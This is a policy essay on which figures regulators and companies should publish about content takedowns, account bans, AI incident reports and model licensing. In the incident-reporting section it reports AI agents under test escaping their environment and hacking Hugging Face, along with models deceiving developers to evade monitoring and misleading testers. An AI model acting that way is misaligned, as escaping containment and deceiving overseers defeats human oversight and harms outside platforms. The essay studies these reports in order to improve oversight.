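Remedies vary even more. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in almost 90 percent of cases, while Meta did so in only about 13 percent. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions. In a March 2026 case, it found that a TikTok video broke the platform's policy on AI-generated content by giving a real newsreader a false voice and matching lip movements for a story about Russian missiles. The video was still online in mid-April.

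## What to publish about takedowns and account bans

When someone sends a notice asking a platform to take down an AI-generated image, the platform decides whether the notice is valid and removes the image or leaves it up. The uploader may then find out, object and get the image back. A regulator could collect a figure at each of these stages, but the main American law on such images doesn't require any of these figures.

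### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, with some exceptions, to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images on request. The person in the image, or someone they authorise, sends a signed notice with contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of their good-faith belief that it isn't consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies. In its guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the law firm Orrick warns that some of these duties remain uncertain.

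The case for a short takedown deadline is strong. People can copy a fake nude of a schoolgirl thousands of times in a weekend, and a court hearing would come too late to help her.

Critics have good reason to fear that platforms will remove lawful speech too. The Act sets no penalty for a false notice, gives uploaders no right to object, and doesn't require platforms to tell them about the removal. American copyright law has a similar notice system, but it lets uploaders send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly lie in a notice liable for damages.

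The penalties also push platforms toward removing images. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a fine of up to $53,088, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). If it removes a lawful image in good faith because the image looked unlawful, nobody can successfully sue it for the removal. If a platform sees only a 2 percent chance that ignoring a request will lead to the maximum fine, the expected cost of leaving the image up is about $1,060, far more than most posts earn.

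There is some evidence that people misuse such tools. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, complains in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that some people use European rules to press it to remove posts they call defamatory. But this is one company's account of different laws, and it doesn't show how common false notices are under the American law.

Even a count of "lawful content removed" would need a definition. The Act's criminal ban on publishing images of adults excludes matters of public concern, but its section on removal doesn't repeat that exception, so a platform may have to remove an image that was legal to publish. A regulator should separately count the removals that the removal section didn't require and those it required even though publishing the image wasn't a crime.

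### What the first months of enforcement have shown

The Act doesn't require platforms or the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, to publish any figures. The FTC (2026) began enforcement in May, opened a website for complaints, and sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to make fake nudes. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain if a platform hadn't acted after 48 hours. The agency doesn't seem to have published how many complaints it has received.

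Even that complaint count could reveal neglect but not excessive removal. The website accepts complaints about platforms that failed to act on a request or have no way to make one, but it wasn't set up for people whose lawful posts have disappeared.

Better figures wouldn't require many new systems. The Record reports that the FTC, in its letters, tells platforms to give each removal request an identifying number so that victims can follow its progress. A platform could use the same number to link the request to the removal, any objection and any restoration.

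The platform would have to record whether each image is real or AI-made, though, because a notice doesn't have to include this and a count of notices therefore can't show how many concerned AI. It would also have to record both when it received the first notice and when it received a valid one. The 48 hours start only with a valid request, so if a victim forgets to sign the notice on Monday and corrects it on Thursday, a removal on Friday is on time. A platform that rejected many notices over small defects could meet every deadline while victims waited for a week.

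Automattic's *Government information requests* gives separate median times for the initial response and the substantive response to government requests for user information. A takedown regime could likewise publish two times, one measured from the first message and one from the completed notice.

### India, where the government asks

In India, officials send many of the removal requests themselves. Since February 20, 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a takedown notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The deadline applies whether or not AI made the content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains that the amendments that set this deadline also require labels on synthetic material.

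The three-hour limit leaves a platform little time to find out whether a fake video of a minister's speech is fraud or satire. It also makes the requester's identity more important, because the official who asks for removal may work for that minister.

Some counts are public. Mishra (2026) reports in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* that government bodies asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026. States made 82 percent of the requests, or about 200,000, and the central government made the other 44,000 or so. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025.

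These two counts are very hard to reconcile. Even if all 244,000 requests had gone to Meta before the end of June, they would leave about 5.2 million restrictions unexplained. Meta may have counted every copy of a post, or restricted posts for reasons unrelated to these requests. Mishra also reports that the government's fact-checking unit has rejected claims of automated blocking by Meta. An outsider can't choose between these explanations without knowing how many restrictions followed from each request. An outsider also can't attribute the 194-fold increase to the new deadline, since Meta might have changed what it counts.

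Takedown figures should also be broken down by legal route, because a combined total would hide a shift from a more open route to a more secretive one. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains that the Indian government has two main ways to get content removed, and that they differ greatly in transparency. Many of the complaints concern Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes officials using it to force removals with little transparency or legal recourse for users.

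Courts are still deciding how far these powers go. The comedian Kunal Kamra has challenged both the amended rules and Sahyog, the government's takedown portal (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). X has asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join the portal (LiveLaw 2026, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*). In August the Supreme Court paused four challenges in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts while the government sought to transfer them to the Supreme Court (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*).

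In October, a High Court held that the government's takedown system must notify affected users, although the rules don't require this. The court based its decision on natural justice, the principle that people should get a fair hearing. Publishing the share of uploaders who were notified, and how soon, would show whether the ruling changed practice.

### Eleven million banned accounts

AI companies also ban their own users. These companies aren't oversight regimes, but a regulator that ordered them to close accounts would need similar records. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from the January edition of that page, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

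| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

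Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose 25-fold. The share of banned users who appealed barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more generous on appeal, or both.

The percentages are approximate because the table doesn't show when the appealed bans were made. If all 42,000 reversals corrected wrong bans from the same six months, at least 0.37 percent of the bans were wrong. The other 356,000 appeals may include some that Anthropic hadn't decided yet.

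The definition also seems to have changed. Anthropic's two older reports describe bans for breaking its Usage Policy, while its January 2026 edition also includes breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The wider definition could explain some of the rise from early to late 2025, but it can't explain the jump in 2026, when the wording stayed the same.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, terms-of-service violations and account creation from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. The published totals don't separate these grounds, so readers can't tell how many bans were for serious violations such as attempted fraud and how many were for signing up from the wrong country. Outsiders also can't calculate the share of all accounts that Anthropic banned, the true error rate, or how long wrongly banned users waited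 to regain access.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for banned accounts, appeals or reinstatements, and its European reports are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company puts warnings under the heading for suspensions, and that one piece of content can lead to several actions. A reader who took the suspension total as the number of banned users would probably get a figure that was far too high.

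The European templates fit chatbots badly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot, and the company says the format isn't always suitable for such a service. When OpenAI had to describe its accuracy for 2024, it reported a 42 percent improvement on an internal test of its moderation software but gave no error rate for the accounts it closed.

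### A mass suspension that appeal figures could miss

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended some users by mistake. It wrote on its status page that an issue had caused accounts to be "incorrectly suspended" and that it had restored access, but it did not say how many accounts were affected. Restoring access took about five hours from when OpenAI identified the problem, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026).

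Appeal figures could easily misrepresent an incident like this. If a company restores 50,000 accounts in bulk, those users don't need to appeal, so a count of successful appeals would leave them out. Some users may also appeal before staff know about the fault, and if staff reject those appeals, the figures will count those wrongful bans as upheld. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a support reply suggested that the company might have processed one user's appeal before it rolled out the wider fix. (The reply dates the incident to July 5, perhaps by mistake.)

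A company should therefore publish bulk restorations separately and correct its appeal figures afterwards. It should also publish how many users it notified when it acted against them. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says only that it "may" do so.

The published figures should also count failures to act. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting form using an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl. Twenty reports are a small sample, and somebody at OpenAI may have read the 19 that got no response. But users can't contest a rejection they never receive, so a report that nobody answers within a fixed time should count as dismissed.

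### Government requests for user data

Anthropic and OpenAI publish better figures on government requests for user data. The table combines their reports for July to December 2025. "Content" means material such as prompts and answers, and "non-content" means details such as names and email addresses.

| Type of request | Anthropic received | Anthropic provided data | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data |
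|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 2 | 75 | 62 (83%) |
| Non-content | 20 | 7 (35%) | 224 | 146 (65%) |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 (10%) |

These disclosure rates have the same weakness as approval rates. OpenAI's higher rate for non-content requests could mean that it resists less or that it received better requests. Anthropic received 20 requests, so a different outcome on one of them would change its rate by five percentage points.

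Anthropic's and OpenAI's account figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. Anthropic lists the accounts covered by the requests it received, including 55 for non-content requests, whereas OpenAI's 307 are accounts whose data it disclosed.

Requests of these three types to OpenAI rose from 309 in late 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026, but its summary page for 2026 doesn't give the number that led to disclosure. None of these figures shows how often a government asked either company to ban someone. The closest figure is in OpenAI's European report for 2025, which lists zero orders from EU member states to remove illegal content or provide information.

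### The fields, filled in for one quarter

Suppose a country has a 48-hour rule for AI-made intimate images and impersonations. Officials can send notices, as well as the people depicted. A large platform gives the regulator a numbered record of each request, and outside reviewers recheck a random sample. The regulator then publishes these figures for the 10,000 requests received in one quarter:

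| Field | Why outsiders need it | Invented quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Officials may ask for removals that protect themselves | 9,000 requests from people depicted, 7,100 granted; 1,000 from officials, 900 granted |
| Legal ground | Satire is more common under some grounds than others | 8,500 intimate images; 1,500 impersonations, including 960 of the officials' requests |
| Deadline met | Late removal may not help a victim | 7,600 of 8,000 removals (95%); median 9 hours |
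| Rejected notices | Rejecting notices can make deadlines easier to meet | 2,000, of which 1,200 were incomplete |
| False notices | Deliberate lies need a different remedy from honest mistakes | 60 confirmed, 45 of them from three people |
| Lawful content removed | Measures excessive removal | 6 of 200 sampled removals for people depicted; 50 of 200 for officials |
| Reports wrongly dismissed | Measures neglect | 30 of 200 sampled rejections |
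| Uploaders told | People can't contest what they don't know about | 6,000 of 8,000; 300 objected |
| Restoration time | A late correction may be worthless | 120 posts restored; median 9 days |

"Lawful content" here means content that the removal rule didn't cover. Scaling up the samples gives about 213 wrong removals requested by the people depicted (3 percent of 7,100) and 225 requested by officials (25 percent of 900). Officials made about a tenth of the requests but accounted for about half of the wrong removals. Chance could move the officials' 25 percent by about six percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between the two rates.

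This doesn't prove that officials abuse the system. Nearly all of their requests concerned impersonation, which is harder to judge because parody can look like fraud, and ordinary people's impersonation requests may have led to errors just as often. To find out, an outsider would need the error rate for each combination of requester and legal ground. If both groups had an error rate of 25 percent for impersonation, the regulator should fix the rule or its guidance before blaming the officials.

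The 95 percent figure overstates how well the platform met deadlines, because it leaves out valid requests the platform rejected. About 300 of the 2,000 rejections were wrong. With the roughly 7,560 correct removals, that makes 7,860 valid requests. If correct and incorrect removals were late equally often, the platform met the deadline for about 7,180 of the valid requests, or 91 percent. In the other 680 or so cases, people either waited too long or didn't get the removal at all.

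Uploaders fared worse. The platform restored 120 posts, but the samples suggest it had wrongly removed about 440. Even if every restoration was justified, around 320 posts that should have stayed up were still down. A quarter of uploaders never heard about the removal. Removal decisions typically took nine hours, and uploaders who got their posts back typically waited nine days.

A penalty for false notices would help only a little here, since the 60 confirmed lies could account for at most 60 of the 440 wrong removals. Blocking the three people who sent 45 of those 60 notices would be quicker. The platform could correct many more mistakes by telling every uploader when their content is removed and deciding objections within two days, and neither step would make a victim wait longer for a removal.

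## What to publish about AI incident reports

Outsiders need to know how many incidents companies failed to report, what the regulator did with the reports it received, and whether it learned enough from them to justify the work it imposed on companies. Incident reports have no approval rate because, unlike takedown notices, they don't require a decision.

### What companies must report

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

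- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
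- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's reporting threshold is high. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack fell below the threshold. Nothing suggests that the hack injured anyone or cost $1 billion, so under the law's definition it could qualify only through the fourth category, which requires the model to deceive its own developer.

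A high reporting threshold reduces paperwork, but it may also defeat the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and too late. A rule that mostly collects reports after somebody is hurt will produce little of that evidence, which is a problem of suitability under the four-part test.

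The state seems to agree. On November 18, 2026, California's governor announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting, citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For incidents, the main remaining difference is how long developers have to report them, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a marked departure.

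The reporting periods also start differently. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that avoids investigating a strange log entry may never trigger the deadline. In New York, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to avoid reporting by not investigating.

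Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report any "serious incident". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring program that illegally rejected women could therefore be a serious incident in Europe, while California's SB 53 wouldn't require anyone to report it. European totals could be far higher than Californian ones for reasons unrelated to safety.

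Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Originally August 2026; in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | August 2025 |
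| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | Without undue delay |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| Public summary | Yearly, first due January 1, 2027 | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 | None required by the article | None required by the article |

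### What California's first summary must contain

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Its first summary goes to the Legislature and the governor. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's official list of agency reports, gives the due date as January 1, 2027.

The law requires very little of it. The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require a breakdown by severity, a count of late reports or any account of what the office did. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't fill these gaps themselves. CalMatters (2025)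 noted that anonymity will also hide which models were involved. (With so few large developers, even an anonymous breakdown might identify one of them.)

The summary covers only the reports that the office has reviewed. Both developers and members of the public can report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. If it is short of staff and leaves the public's reports unread, the summary will omit those incidents. The office should therefore publish the number of reports it received as well as the number it reviewed.

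The office's totals might also omit urgent cases, because a developer must disclose an imminent danger within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The office should explain whether its totals include incidents that reached another agency first.

California's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, even one that doesn't require developers to tell the state. The state's count of reports could then fall sharply without any change in the number of incidents. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers who report under a federal standard to send the state copies at the same time.

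California could easily report zero critical safety incidents for a year in which its governor counted dozens of escapes from test environments, and both figures would be correct. If the state then widens its definition of an incident, the count will jump, and critics will probably blame more dangerous models. To prevent this, the office should count incidents under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

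### Eighty-four stapler reports

A public count of incidents can be badly misleading, as it was for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of device injuries and malfunctions in a searchable database called MAUDE. For 2016, MAUDE showed 84 such reports about surgical staplers. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that nearly 10,000 other reports of stapler malfunctions that year had gone into a database the public couldn't see. A surgeon who relied on MAUDE would have missed more than 99 percent of the reports.

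The FDA used to let manufacturers file brief summaries of well-known problems instead of full individual reports. This was a reasonable way to save time, but the FDA could have done it without keeping the numbers from the public. It ended the programme in 2019 and released the older data. An AI regulator could also let companies bundle minor incidents into one short quarterly filing, as long as the regulator counts every bundled incident in the published total.

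Even the full total wouldn't give a failure rate. The FDA warns against calculating rates from these reports because the reports are often incomplete or unverified, many incidents go unreported, and the data don't show how many devices are in use.

### How much goes unreported

Medicine also has some of the best evidence on under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the side effects that doctors and others had reported to the authorities with those that researchers found by more intensive methods, such as going through patients' records. The under-reporting rate is

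1 − reported cases / cases found by the intensive search

The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, so in a typical study the authorities received reports of six in every 100 side effects. Most serious side effects also went unreported. Across five studies in general practice, the median was 95 percent for all side effects and 80 percent for serious ones. Across five hospital studies, the median for serious side effects was 95 percent.

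This evidence does not justify multiplying AI incident counts by 17. Many of the doctors had no legal duty to report, while AI developers do, and a busy doctor may not know whether a drug caused a patient's rash. The studies' estimates also varied widely. The middle half ranged from 82 to 98 percent of cases unreported, which correspond to multipliers of about six and 50.

Somebody has to search for incidents without relying on the reports, and in AI this has happened mostly by accident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that after the OpenAI hack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A count of known escapes made before that search would have been too low, and no official form would have revealed the undercount.

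### More incidents or more reports

MI5 reported more errors when it audited its staff more closely, and AI incident counts could rise for the same reason. A company that buys better monitoring software might report 50 incidents where it used to report 20.

Companies also differ in how many of their incidents they learn about. In June 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its first counts of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda 90. But Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while other manufacturers often learn about a crash only when a customer complains. The agency warned against using the numbers to compare companies, partly because it didn't know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the systems on.

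AI companies have the same problem in a more extreme form. A developer can read the logs of a model it runs on its own servers, but as Matias and Zhang point out, it usually can't if it releases the weights for anyone to download. It might then report nothing while its model causes serious harm. They recommend collecting reports along the whole supply chain, including from the companies that deploy a model.

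Incident counts therefore need a denominator that measures how much people used the systems. Suppose one company reports ten incidents in two billion tasks that its agents carried out, and another reports four in 100 million. The first has five incidents per billion tasks and the second has 40, so the company with fewer reports has eight times the incident rate. Usage can also change quickly. Meta released an agent system called Muse in September 2026, and it had more than four million users by early October.

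No single denominator works for every incident. The number of users would be useless for the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a company's own testing. For incidents like that, a regulator could use the number of hours agents ran inside the company. Both state laws already require each report to state whether the incident involved internal use (for New York, see New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), so the regulator could sort the incidents without asking for more information.

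The number of registered developers will give New York another useful denominator for incident reports. Large developers must register with the state by January 1, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. If 12 companies register and only three ever report an incident, the state can ask the other nine about their monitoring.

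Incentives also affect the number of reports. A large developer that fails to report an incident in New York risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The penalty encourages reporting if the company expects the state to find out anyway, but Matias and Zhang think the Act also gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. If New York tried something similar, a jump in reports would probably be a sign of success.

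To tell whether a rise in incident reports reflects better reporting or worse safety, an outsider should look at how the regulator first learned about each incident. Suppose reports double from 50 to 100 while severe incidents stay at ten, and the share of incidents that the regulator first learned about from the press or a whistleblower falls from 40 to 15 percent. Companies are then probably reporting more of what happens. If severe incidents double too and that share stays at 40 percent, worse safety is the more likely explanation.

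### Matching official reports against public ones

A regulator can estimate what is missing from its incident reports by comparing them with an independent list, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

The regulator would first have to remove the public incidents that the law doesn't cover, which under SB 53 would be nearly all of them. It would then match the rest by date, system and type of harm to the reports companies had filed. If 50 public incidents qualified and companies had reported 30 of them, the reporting rate for qualifying public incidents would be 60 percent.

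Outsiders can't do this matching with an anonymous summary, because they can't tell which incidents it covers. California's office would have to do it and publish the result.

It is tempting to go further and treat the two lists like two auditors who check the same records, using their overlap to estimate the total. That works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. With AI incidents it usually does, because the same spectacular failure attracts journalists and frightens the company's lawyers into reporting it. In this invented example, there were really 200 incidents:

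| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Reported by companies | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| In the public database | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| On both lists | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The overlap method multiplies the two lists and divides by the number of matches:

55 × 43 / 32 = 74

The estimate misses 126 of the 200 incidents, nearly all of them quiet. Because companies reported 32 of the 43 incidents in the database, they seem to have reported 74 percent of all incidents, when they reported only 27.5 percent. But if companies mostly report failures in their laboratories while journalists mostly find harm to consumers, the lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

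A better second list would include incidents that journalists never heard about. AI company employees may know about some of these. California will have the beginnings of such a list, because the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, also starting on January 1, 2027. It would be useful to count how many of those reports described critical safety incidents, and how many of those incidents the companies had already reported.

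Random inspection would be better. An inspector could read a company's internal logs from a few randomly chosen weeks, much as the medical researchers read patients' records. If the inspector found 20 reportable incidents and the company had reported eight of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 40 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 19 to 64 percent. This method would still miss incidents that were never logged. Matias and Zhang warn that training gives some AI models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to minimise this problem.

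### The fields, filled in for one year

Suppose an AI agency gives each incident a number when it first hears about it, and attaches every later report and demand to that number. The agency learns of 120 incidents in a year and publishes these figures six months after the year ends, when it has closed all of them:

| Field | Invented year | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 12 severe, 108 minor | Whether the other figures concern serious harm |
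| Source | Companies reported 7 severe and 93 minor incidents first | Neglect by companies that rarely report |
| First learned of elsewhere | 5 severe, 15 minor | Neglect by companies |
| Late reports | 15 of the companies' 100 first reports | Neglect, or a deadline that is too short |
| Closed without action | 3 severe, 81 minor | Neglect if severe; possible excess if minor |
| Follow-up demands | 260, including 180 about minor incidents | Excess |
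| Corrective measures | After 9 severe and 27 minor incidents | Neglect if rare after severe incidents |
| Median time to closure | 140 days if severe, 20 if minor | Neglect if slow |
| Companies' reporting hours | 3,000 for first reports, 6,000 for follow-up | Excess |

The agency should also publish the usage figures and the definition of an incident that applied that year.

Companies were first to report 86 percent of the minor incidents but only 58 percent of the severe ones. Twelve severe incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, but the agency could explain what happened in the five that companies didn't report first. Perhaps a journalist reported an incident an hour before the company did. If the company had instead known about it for a month, that would be much worse than any of the 15 late reports about minor faults.

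The agency should also explain why it closed three severe incidents without action. The company may have fixed the problem before it filed the report, or the agency may have lacked the staff to pursue it. A short list of reasons for closing a case would let readers tell these apart. The agency should separate the corrective measures it ordered from those the company volunteered, and record how many it checked, because a company can promise a fix and never make it.

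The follow-up demands about minor incidents are the clearest sign of excess. If every demand took equally long to answer, companies spent about 4,150 hours on these, and only 27 of the incidents led to any corrective measure, or roughly 154 hours for each. That time may be justified if the fixes prevented something serious, but companies might have made most of them without being asked. The agency could test this by sending follow-up demands for a randomly chosen half of minor incidents and comparing how many problems companies fixed, and how many came back, in each half.

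This agency is probably too heavy-handed with minor incidents and too slow with severe ones. Moving some of the staff who wrote those 180 demands to the severe cases would reduce the burden on companies and might shorten the 140-day wait.

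## What to publish about AI licences and release approvals

A licensing agency decides whether to approve a model before the model can cause an incident, so the agency's mistakes are hard to see. The harm from a dangerous model it approved may come a year later, and people may never learn that a model it blocked was safe.

### From first inquiry to revocation

Suppose a company wants to release a new model in a country with a full licensing law. The company informally asks the licensing agency whether the model needs a licence, then shows the agency a draft application. The agency, or a private tester it trusts, tests the model, for instance by trying to get its help with a cyberattack. The agency may propose conditions, such as releasing the model to 1,000 business customers first. The company then files the final application, and the agency approves or refuses it. The licence may expire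 after a year unless the company renews it, and the agency can revoke it if the model proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

A company can give up at any point before the decision, and a count of final applications leaves out every company that gives up before filing one.

Renewals can inflate the approval rate. If the agency approves eight of ten new models, its approval rate is 80 percent. If it also renews 30 old licences without close review and counts them as approved applications, the rate rises to 95 percent. The agency should therefore report new licences, renewals and revocations separately.

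### Captured by industry, or obstructing it

If a state agency approves nearly every licence, critics will suspect that the industry has captured it, since its staff may rely on the companies for technical knowledge or hope to work for them one day. They will suspect obstruction if it refuses most applications, because officials who would take the blame for a disaster, but not for blocking a useful product, have a reason to refuse whenever they are in doubt.

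The approval rate can't show whether an agency is too lenient or too strict, because it leaves out companies that decide not to file. Suppose two agencies each receive ten final applications and approve nine. At the first agency, 11 companies had made inquiries, and one dropped its model after tests showed that it could help someone make a nerve agent. At the second, 40 companies had made inquiries, and 30 gave up, mostly because the tests would have cost more than they expected to earn.

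The number of abandoned applications is the most important figure missing from an approval rate, and the agency should publish it with the reasons they were abandoned. If those 30 companies had given up because the tests found real dangers, the second agency might have prevented more harm than the first. Companies won't always be candid about this. One whose model failed a nerve agent test may say that its commercial plans changed, so the agency should record the last test result it saw as well as the company's explanation.

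An agency can also be both captured and obstructive. A large company may welcome an expensive licence because it can afford the tests and its smaller competitors can't. The agency would then approve nearly everything the large companies file, while newcomers would drop out at the inquiry stage.

### Who would test the models

Congress has been considering release approval for over a year. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an early bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would have run the tests and given developers feedback. That feedback would keep many weak applications from being counted, as a judge's comments on draft warrants do.

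In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models and a general duty of care for AI companies. As of December 2026, the three main bills are the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

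The bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act a model needs approval, so it stays off the market if the agency never decides. Under a power to block, a company can release the model unless the agency acts. A licensing agency should therefore publish how long companies wait for a decision, and an agency with a blocking power should publish how many models it examined and did not block. Without the second figure, "no models blocked" could mean that the agency checked 40 models and found them safe, or that it checked none.

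The bills also differ in who does the testing. Hashim and colleagues explain that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Embedded evaluators would probably find problems sooner, but those problems would be harder to count, because an evaluator could mention a dangerous result in conversation and the company could retrain the model within days without anyone filing a document. To record such cases, the agency would have to assign each model an identifying number when testing starts.

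The original version of the FRONTIER Act requires each of the largest developers to hire an outside verification organisation. If developers can choose their tester, some may look for a lenient one, just as some Utah police officers waited for a lenient judge. The agency should publish results for each tester and how many times developers changed testers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement relying on CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would bind only in proportion to the centre's capacity. If staff can test six models properly and ten arrive, the agency has to test some of them badly or make some companies wait. Publishing both the number of staff and the hours spent on each model would help outsiders tell which it chose.

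The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but that promise does not cover the regulator. In November the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so there is time to add a reporting duty for the regulator. That duty should cover the emergency powers first because, as Hashim and colleagues report, the government could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

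### Blocks that could end without publication

The original FRONTIER Act contains a fairly detailed publication duty that still leaves gaps. Members of both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version. The details below come from the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

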